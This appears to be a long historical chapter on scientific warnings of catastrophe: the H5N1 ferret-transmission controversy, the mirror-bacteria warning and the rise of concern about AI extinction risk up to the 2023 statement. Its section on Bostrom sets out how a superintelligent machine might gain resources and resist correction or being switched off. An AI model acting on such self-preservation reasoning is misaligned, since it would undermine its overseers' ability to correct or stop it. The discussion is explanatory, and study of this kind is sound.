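The bird flu virus H5N1 seldom infects people and hardly ever passes from one person to another. But nearly 60% of the people known to have caught it had died, according to Scientific American. (The true share was probably lower, because doctors seldom test people who are only mildly ill.)

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made an H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Virologists study ferrets because flu affects them much as it affects people. According to Science, the conference newspaper quoted Fouchier as calling the result "very bad news, indeed" and saying that the virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu. In November he said it was probably one of the most dangerous viruses anyone could make. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison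 had independently made another such virus, and both men had submitted papers to journals.

Knight Science Journalism, a site that reviews science reporting, found that few of the early articles tried to calm readers. Some went further than Fouchier had. *Scientific American* reported that the altered viruses spread readily between humans, which nobody had tested. Applying animal results to people is one of the exaggerations that Sumner and colleagues counted in health news. But on the blog virology.ws, the virologist Vincent Racaniello blamed scientists for the hype. He cited remarks by Fouchier and by Paul Keim, who chaired the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government. Keim had said he could not think of a scarier pathogen.

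In December the board asked the two journals to leave out details that might help someone copy the work. Fouchier then told the news agency AFP that the biosecurity threat was "not as big as everybody thinks" (*Killer flu virus threat over-hyped*, 2011). He said recreating the virus would take highly skilled people, a large team and special facilities. This was a reasonable answer to fears of terrorism, but it did not address the risk of an accident in a laboratory that already had these resources.

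### The board changes its mind

The board had wanted the journals to publish the conclusions and share the details only with people who needed them. This compromise proved unworkable, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), so the board had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them at all.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. The moratorium lasted a year. Unlike the biologists who called for a pause in 1974 because they were worried about their own work, the flu researchers thought their experiments were worth doing, and stopped mainly to give themselves time to persuade others.

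In late February, Fouchier gave a milder account of the virus at a meeting in Washington, saying that it spread less well than seasonal flu and that none of the ferrets that caught it through the air had died. The next month, the board reviewed revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's, and both had appeared by the end of June.

Fouchier gave two contradictory accounts of how well the virus spread in the same experiments. He had reason to impress his audience in Malta in September, but by February he needed to reassure the board. Other scientists could not easily judge between the accounts because the evidence was in the paper that the board had asked *Science* not to print in full. A careful description in Malta might have prevented much of the dispute.

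### One in a thousand or one in 33 billion

Supporters of the research expected it to help health officials recognise dangerous strains early and prepare vaccines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Studies of deadly H5N1 bird flu mutations test scientific ethics*. Fouchier also hoped it would push countries where H5N1 was widespread to do more to prevent a pandemic. Critics replied that the virus might adapt to people through different genetic changes, and that researchers could learn much the same things from safer experiments. American officials compiled a list of worrying changes to look for, but how much time such a list would save is unknown because there has not yet been an H5N1 pandemic.

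The main danger was an accident. Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, told Scientific American that an escaped flu virus would quickly spread around the world, unlike most of the germs that laboratories keep under the strictest containment. Researchers estimate the yearly chance of such an outbreak by multiplying the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then spreads widely.

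In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that each laboratory working on engineered flu viruses had between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. They multiplied the yearly chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that such an infection would cause a pandemic. They based the first on the records of American high-containment laboratories, which had reported four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year. They took the second, 5 to 60%, from models of how outbreaks grow. The virologist Ron Fouchier replied in 2015 that his laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

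These estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Lipsitch and Inglesby used an average for many laboratories, while Fouchier lowered his estimate of the risk for each of his own precautions, such as protective equipment, vaccination and quarantine. As with reactors, a single mistake can defeat several precautions at once. In 2014 a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, accidentally contaminated a sample of a milder flu virus with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory. Staff who do not know what they are handling may not take the right precautions.

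Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate also has weaknesses. It relies on a rate based on only four infections, and an experiment on ferrets cannot establish that a virus would spread among people. But Fouchier's figure is much harder to believe, for the reason Ord and colleagues gave in the debate about colliders. If there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that his reasoning is wrong and the lower of the rival estimates is right, the risk is about one in 10 million a year, over 3,000 times his figure. The true risk in a careful laboratory could still be well below one in 10,000 a year.

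### American policy since 2014

The contaminated sample was one of several accidents at government laboratories in 2014. That October, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might produce more dangerous versions of flu viruses or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. People call such work gain-of-function research, though the term can also cover harmless changes. The pause ended in December 2017, when officials began to review the riskiest proposals one by one.

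Covid-19 made the argument angrier, because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan where researchers with American funding had altered bat viruses. Others thought the evidence pointed to an origin in animals. In May 2024 the Biden administration extended special reviews to more kinds of research, though fewer than it had first proposed, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that Lipsitch gave the new policy an A minus. He was disappointed that the public would not learn details of the risky projects.

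The rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace them and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced them more than a year later. It bans federal funding for research with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a germ that spreads more easily, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent board must review borderline proposals. Researchers may still design dangerous organisms on a computer, unless the work involves countries or institutions that the government distrusts.

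CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November 2026 as the policy's planned start. Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter controls for years, said officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

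Some evidence already suggests that controls can be too strict. Officials suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *Why new American rules on high-risk pathogen research are controversial* (2026), a Chinese report. The suspensions will last until agencies issue guidance and set up the reviews. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so an accident with it is unlikely to cause the sudden pandemic that the rules are meant to prevent. But the disease kills more than a million people a year, and delaying research on it could lead to more deaths.

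### Left-handed and right-handed life

A footnote in the 2026 policy also bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but rotating one never makes it match the other. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones.

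Chemists can already make some mirror molecules. The body breaks these down slowly, so they could be useful as long-lasting drugs. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made entirely of mirror molecules. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, explain why mirror bacteria might be dangerous. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, and a defence that fits left-handed proteins may not fit right-handed ones, just as a left glove does not fit a right hand. In experiments, immune cells had trouble cutting up mirror proteins, a step needed to alert other cells, and the proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies.

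Bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy immune system kills them. If it failed to kill mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the host, without needing the special abilities that ordinary germs use to cause disease. In 1977, specialists judged the laboratory strain K-12 safe partly because it could not resist the body's defences, but a mirror bacterium might resist them simply because its molecules were reversed.

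The same could be true in animals and plants. Outside the body, the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would also have less food available, since many natural nutrients would have the wrong handedness for them. Adamala and colleagues argue that enough nutrients have no handedness for mirror bacteria to grow in many places.

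### A warning before the fact

Smith (2025) told a workshop in *Opening remarks* that a letter in *Science* had already warned in 1992 that mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life, and that an article in *Wired* made a similar point in 2010. These warnings had little effect. In February 2019, Stephen Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest exciting, high-risk projects to the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic science, and settled on mirror bacteria as a strong candidate. That year the foundation made two grants worth nearly $4 million to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*.

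Also in 2019, Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder concerned with catastrophic risks, began paying for biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Someone on its staff had suggested looking into mirror life. Kate Adamala, one of four researchers who shared the government money, gradually came to doubt the project, a process she called "kind of a slow boiling over a few months" in a CNN story reproduced by updategamers.netlify.app (2025).

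In December 2024 Adamala, Esvelt and 36 other scientists published their warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that nobody be allowed to try to make mirror bacteria, even weakened ones, because someone could later remove the weaknesses. They wanted research on mirror molecules to continue but saw few benefits in a whole mirror cell, since the drugs it could make can be made in other ways. A ban would therefore give up little, so it is worth adopting even if the danger is improbable.

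Several of the signatories had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Giving up that goal was a sacrifice, like the one the biologists of 1974 made, and is good evidence that they meant what they wrote. The number of signatures is weaker evidence, because the 38 scientists worked from a shared analysis. A funder that looks for catastrophic risks also has some reason to welcome a new one. But most of the group wrote that they had been sceptical at first, and the group included specialists in immunology and ecology whose careers did not depend on the answer.

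### Meetings, money and rules

The authors who raised the alarm set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to continue the discussion, and the fund paid for much of the debate that followed. Nearly 100 scientists and ethicists met in Paris in June 2025, and others met in Manchester that September. The fund also asked the National Academies to hold a workshop in Washington, and helped pay for a meeting of more than 125 people that universities in Arizona and Nevada organised, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025).

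The voluntary response was quick. According to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*, Adamala said that virtually everyone who had been interested in making mirror cells had agreed not to. By February 2026 several American funders were refusing to support such work, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reported that the people who wrote the warning knew of nobody still pursuing it. UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural agency, called for a moratorium.

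Laws have been slower to follow. The American ban of July 2026 covers only federal funding, and *Huxiu* found that no government had yet outlawed the research. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise the United States to start work on laws and treaties now because these take years. They expect defences against mirror bacteria to be of limited help.

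### Doubts about the threat

The biochemist Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin disputed the threat and objected to raising an alarm so early, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Ting Zhu, a leading maker of mirror molecules in China, defended the field in *Nature* in September 2025 against calls to stop it.

Experts disagree on how soon anyone could make a mirror bacterium. Adamala and colleagues thought it would take at least a decade. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that most experts estimate ten to thirty years, while the cell biologist Stuart Newman told GMWatch that he expected it in about five. Nobody has yet built even an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts.

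Participants in the workshop that the fund had requested had mixed views on its warning. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records one participant's view that significant evidence for judging the threat was lacking, and a wide range of opinion on how immune systems would respond. One member of the planning committee thought it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk. James Smith, who represented the fund, wanted clear technical milestones at which researchers would stop and review the evidence. Ellington, despite his earlier objections, suggested one possible milestone.

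The *Science Focus* article *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" with the phrase in its title. This is compatible with the disagreement at the workshop. A scientist who puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand can oppose making mirror bacteria as firmly as one who puts it at one in two, because neither expects much benefit from them. Researchers can also reduce the uncertainty without making the bacteria, for example by testing how animals' immune systems respond to mirror proteins. By contrast, the most informative experiment on a virus that might spread among people would also be the most dangerous.

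Critics quoted by GMWatch suspected that scientists had another motive for worrying about something hypothetical, which was to avoid hard questions about the origin of Covid-19 and the regulation of gain-of-function research. This does not fit at least one signatory, Inglesby, who had called for a moratorium on the riskiest flu experiments ten years earlier.

### When a warning creates a hazard

The two groups had different opportunities to influence their press coverage. Fouchier described his virus about nine months before anyone could read the full paper, so reporters had little to check his words against. The mirror-life group released its article and technical report together, so reporters could consult both and find critics such as Ellington. Headlines have still overstated the evidence. A November 2026 article about a possible way to detect mirror organisms was titled *Scientists Fear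 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026), although the danger the 2024 group could not rule out was to a substantial fraction of species.

Even accurate publicity can be harmful if it gives someone a dangerous idea. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then second in command of al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that the group had noticed biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda then started a small weapons programme, which failed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard. The advisory board had a different concern about the flu papers, that they might teach someone a method.

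The risk that a warning will draw attention has to be weighed against the accidents it prevents. Suppose that well-meaning researchers had a 10% chance of creating mirror bacteria within thirty years, and that a warning halved it. The warning would then do more harm than good only if it raised the chance of someone creating them maliciously by more than five percentage points. That seems unlikely while the work would take large teams, a lot of money and scientific advances that nobody has made. In 2019 the people closest to attempting it were well-meaning researchers with a government grant, and a public warning could reach them.

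Fouchier's announcement is harder to defend on these grounds. The virus already existed, and he could have warned health officials without publicly saying how dangerous it was. Calling it one of the most dangerous viruses anyone could make also advertised it to people who wanted such a virus.

The balance between openness and secrecy about mirror bacteria could change as the techniques become cheaper. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who signed the 2024 warning, has said that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published work. If so, silence about the danger would not have removed the temptation, but publishing more technical details could increase it. The 2026 American policy lists "information hazard" among the harms that can make research ineligible for funding, but does not define the term.

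## Artificial intelligence before 2023: how extinction risk gained attention and money

The first warnings about artificial intelligence (AI), like those about mirror bacteria, came long before anyone could build what they described. Biologists quickly heeded the 2024 warning about mirror life, but for half a century AI researchers mostly ignored or dismissed the idea that their machines might endanger humanity. Opinion began to shift in 2014, and by 2026 donors were giving more than a billion dollars a year to work on the problem.

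### The last invention

In 1951, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, believed that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. He concluded that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012). I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, developed this idea into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

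Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

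I. J. Good thought that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose the machine's first redesign of itself takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last. The machine could then go through any number of redesigns within two years, until it reached a physical limit. If each redesign instead takes twice as long as the last, the machine will finish only three in the first decade. Nobody in 1965 had any evidence about which case was more realistic.

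Good was hopeful at the time, and opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He later changed his mind, but hardly anyone knew. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* describes a biographical note that Good wrote for an award ceremony in 1998. In it, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat got a copy from Good's assistant after Good died.

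### Broken promises

AI's record of overpromising gave researchers a practical reason to leave such ideas to novelists. In 1958 the US Navy presented the Perceptron, an early neural network, a system that learns by adjusting the connections between simple artificial neurons. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could.

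Funding for AI fell when results disappointed. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review of the field for the British government's science funders, who then cut their support for most AI research. American military funders also became stricter. In the 1980s companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. These were expensive to maintain and failed on unfamiliar problems, and the market collapsed late in the decade. Researchers called these periods of reduced funding "AI winters", and some began to describe their work as machine learning or informatics to avoid the term "AI".

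After this, a scientist who talked about superhuman machines sounded like the people who had brought on the AI winters. Warning about such machines was as risky as promising them, because both implied the machines were possible. The fear of repeating old hype therefore also discouraged research on the danger.

### Asilomar again

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later became prominent critics of warnings about AI. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, which the organisers chose partly for its association with the biologists' meeting there in 1975.

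*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, by the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. The group that examined these questions suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Some members also wanted research to define an intelligence explosion properly and help show how likely one was. The group was ready to reassure the public before anyone had done that research, as Brookhaven's director had been in 1999.

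The interim report gave no probability and little reason for the panel's lack of concern, except that progress had been steady and AI scientists themselves found it somewhat disappointing. This described the previous decades fairly but was a poor guide to the next one. The panel did better on nearer dangers, warning that criminals or hostile governments might one day use AI to make computer viruses more capable and calling for research on defences before that happened.

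### *Superintelligence* and the Terminator

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so an extremely capable machine could pursue almost any aim. A self-driving car that becomes a better driver still goes to the address its passenger gives it. Bostrom also argued that most aims lead to some of the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off, because these steps help a machine achieve more. A superintelligent machine with a slightly wrong goal might therefore resist correction without any hostility towards people.

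Others had made these points before, but Brundage (2015) found the book markedly clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier work. Its tone was also different. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace much of the earlier thinking to enthusiasts such as Ray Kurzweil, who expected a "Singularity" in which humans would merge with machines, and whose critics accused him of preaching a religion. Later writers dropped this language, but Fisher and Severini doubt that they also dropped the underlying belief that technology is bound to keep accelerating. In Fisher and Severini's view, experts disagree about AI's future largely because they hold different philosophies of technological change, and knowing how the software works cannot settle that disagreement.

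Famous people then took up the subject. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned in *The Independent* that creating AI might be the last great event in human history, unless people learned to avoid the risks. One of his three co-authors was Frank Wilczek, whose letter about strangelets had led to alarmed newspaper coverage in 1999. In August Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Newspapers often illustrated such stories with the metal skeleton from the *Terminator* films, which implied that the danger was a robot that hated people, nearly the opposite of Bostrom's argument.

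The Future of Life Institute, a new charity co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, tried a quieter approach. In January 2015 it held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people who worried about AI, and kept reporters out so that everyone could speak freely. The resulting open letter said that AI had great potential benefits and called for research to make it "robust and beneficial", but did not mention extinction. Horvitz and Selman signed it, and so did Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, who thought fears of a machine takeover were misplaced.

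The letter's mild wording attracted signatures but made them hard to interpret, because a signatory might fear extinction or only want more reliable software. Many news reports still led with Hawking, Musk and killer robots. A few days later, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. It awarded about $7 million to 37 projects in the first round.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reply to the warnings. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a post on a discussion site, quotes it at length. Ng said that people might one day colonise Mars and suffer from overpopulation and pollution there, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away and that he did not know how anyone could usefully work on it.

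Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, answered in 2019 with *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that when to start work depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thought the comparison with Mars was misleading, because companies and governments were already spending vast sums on more capable AI. He thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

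This answers Ng's point about distance but only part of his point about usefulness. An asteroid's path is known and engineers can work out how to deflect it, whereas in 2015 nobody knew what an advanced AI system would look like. Some early research did prove irrelevant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, then the largest group working on the problem, paid little attention to deep learning, the technique behind today's systems. Other early work remained relevant, such as research on training machines from people's judgments of their behaviour. Ng's timescale of centuries now looks much too long. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that many experts think AI could transform the world within a few years.

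Russell also disputed Etzioni's account of what experts believed. In 2016 Etzioni asked leading AI researchers when machines would become superintelligent. Because 67.5% thought it would take more than 25 years, he concluded that experts did not see a threat. Russell himself had answered that it would take more than 25 years. His reply with a co-author, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Etzioni had never asked about danger. Bostrom had done so in an earlier survey, and more than half of his respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. A weakness of Bostrom's survey was that many respondents came from conferences on human-level AI, which people who think it impossible seldom attend.

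Official reassurance continued in the same period. Horvitz's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the AAAI panel had led to a standing project at Stanford. The project's first report, in 2016, found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind", according to Stanford's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*. That was compatible with Russell's view, which concerned the longer term. But the report added that superhuman robots were probably not possible, and Russell complained that it offered no evidence for this. He suspected that researchers were being tribal, defending AI against a perceived attack by denying that it could ever succeed. Smalley had defended nanotechnology against fears of self-replicating robots in much the same way.

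### Why the subject became respectable

Famous names, careful wording, money and technical progress all arrived within about two years, so their effects are hard to separate. The best evidence comes from Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical panel. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides on the change of opinion, Selman recalls that the panel had found outsiders' warnings "too alarmist". Five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. Neural networks had improved dramatically once researchers had enough data and computing power. Selman notes that the field had not predicted this, and that many researchers had given up on such networks. The surprise gave experts less reason to trust their earlier judgements about which advances were far off.

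Selman's account is that of one participant, but earlier history supports it. Bill Joy was famous, and his 2000 essay warning about intelligent robots was very widely read, yet hardly any AI researchers took up the problem. Hawking and Musk reached the public when the technology was visibly improving. Their fame also had a drawback among researchers, who could easily dismiss a physicist and a businessman as outsiders. Etzioni compared fears like theirs to those of weavers who attacked mechanical looms.

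It was harder to say this about Russell. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) treated his 2019 book *Human Compatible* as proof that top scientists now considered the subject worth writing about. Careful wording helped such scientists join in without endorsing the headlines. In its *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018), the Future of Life Institute credits its own conference and grants with helping to "mainstream AI safety". The grants gave academics a reason to work on the problem, but Musk paid for them only after the researchers had met and signed the letter. Technical progress probably did the most to change researchers' minds, and money probably did the most to turn their interest into jobs.

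### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, a research company Musk had helped found, announced GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a text, so it can also write. GPT-2 was given a made-up opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and continued the story fluently for several paragraphs, although OpenAI acknowledged that the sample took ten tries.

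OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and a version about a twelfth the size of the full model, but withheld the full model and the training data. It feared that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate abuse or spam, but did not claim that GPT-2 threatened humanity. It described the decision as an experiment, meant to start a discussion about what AI researchers should publish, and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

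The headlines were less tentative. *The Guardian* reported that the system might be too dangerous to release. The British newspaper *Metro* said Musk's OpenAI had built an AI so powerful that it had to be locked up for the good of humanity, although Musk had left the company's board a year earlier. Some reporters had tried the model before the announcement, but most researchers could not test it.

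Many researchers were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while making its results impossible to reproduce. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University thought the model was a modest advance on published work and titled a blog post *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. OpenAI also had a reason to want attention, since a month later it set up a for-profit company to attract investors.

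OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. That August two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full model, made with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners had found some grounds for concern, however. Readers in a Cornell University survey gave the full model's news stories an average credibility score of 6.9 out of 10, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

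Nine months without visible misuse was weak evidence of safety, because few people had the full model for most of that time and machine-written spam is hard to recognise. Stronger evidence came in 2024, when OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its much better later models to write comments and articles. None had gained a large audience as a result. The misuse OpenAI had feared did occur, but GPT-2 was too weak to cause much of it.

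Withholding GPT-2 delayed other researchers by only a few months, but it also achieved little, because two graduates could copy the model. The lasting harm was to OpenAI's credibility. People who remembered only the headlines could cite GPT-2 as a false alarm whenever a company held back a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

### Spending on safety and on AI

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) is the earliest careful count of spending on AI safety. It covers the budgets of groups that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, including a rough estimate for researchers at AI companies, but leaves out other work on reliable software that might also reduce that risk. By this definition, spending in 2014 was $1.75 million, almost all of it at two institutes.

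The *AI safety funder bulletin* is the broadest list of donations, totaling about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Many entries are best guesses, some money is counted twice when one fund gives to another, and the list omits what governments and AI companies spend on their own safety research. For comparison, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks corporate investment in AI, including mergers, minority stakes, private investment and share offerings.

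| Year | AI safety | What the safety figure counts | Corporate investment in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Budgets of groups working on existential risk from AI | $19.0 billion |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Same | $25.4 billion |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Same | $33.8 billion |
| 2025 | About $550 million | Donations by the main funders | $581.7 billion |

Corporate investment in AI was nearly 8,000 times spending on AI safety in 2015 and about 1,000 times in 2025. These ratios are rough because the recent safety figure uses a looser definition and includes grants that will last several years, while the investment figure includes money that went to the previous owners of AI companies rather than to research. Safety spending has clearly grown faster in proportion, but the gap in dollars is more than twenty times as large as it was in 2015.

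Most of the recent growth comes from one donor, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its largest safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation, Resolution, is nearly fifty times what the whole field spent in 2015. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalls that ten years ago people found the organisation's interest in AI safety "really weird" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

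Spending on AI itself has also accelerated in 2026. Generative AI companies raised $217.7 billion in the first half of the year, about twice the total for all of 2025, by S&P Global's (2026) count. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on data centres and other capital projects this year (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the figure for five companies at up to $828 billion. Not all of this capital spending is for AI, but even $720 billion is about 400 times the expected donations to safety.

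Much of the next funding for AI safety may come from the success of AI companies. According to The Next Web (2026), the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. The funder bulletin forecasts that about a quarter of this will go to work related to AI safety. Smith cites an estimate that if OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, their shareholders could add $370 billion to charitable funds. Researchers who study the dangers of AI would then depend on donors whose wealth rises with the value of the companies building it.

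## The 2023 extinction statement and the charges of distraction and false alarm

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot far more capable than GPT-2, and within months it had more than 100 million users. Researchers who had spent years trying to interest the public in extinction risk now had its attention, and in the spring of 2023 they published two short appeals. Many critics replied that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. Others said warnings about the end of the world always turn out to be false.

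### The pause letter and the statement

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, quote the letter's question about whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Other questions were about propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs.

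Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, signed the letter, and more than 30,000 people eventually joined them. Some of the early signatures were fake, including one in the name of Yann LeCun, who disagreed with the letter. No laboratory paused, and Musk founded an AI company, xAI, the same month.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a charity in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called for no particular measure. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared computing's highest award for their work on neural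 networks. Hinton had left Google a few weeks earlier to speak freely. The 2015 open letter had attracted doubters such as LeCun by leaving out extinction, but he did not sign the 2023 statement.

News organisations around the world reported the statement the same day, usually with the word "extinction" in the headline. The headlines did not exaggerate, because the statement itself used the word and was a single sentence short enough to print in full.

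Governments responded quickly. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at the matter very carefully. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration that AI might cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models. No government imposed the moratorium proposed in the March letter.

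### Pandemics and nuclear war

The signatories compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which let them say how seriously to take the danger without giving a probability, on which they would never have agreed. The comparison also grouped a danger that nobody had yet seen with two well-known ones that governments already handled through treaties and international agencies.

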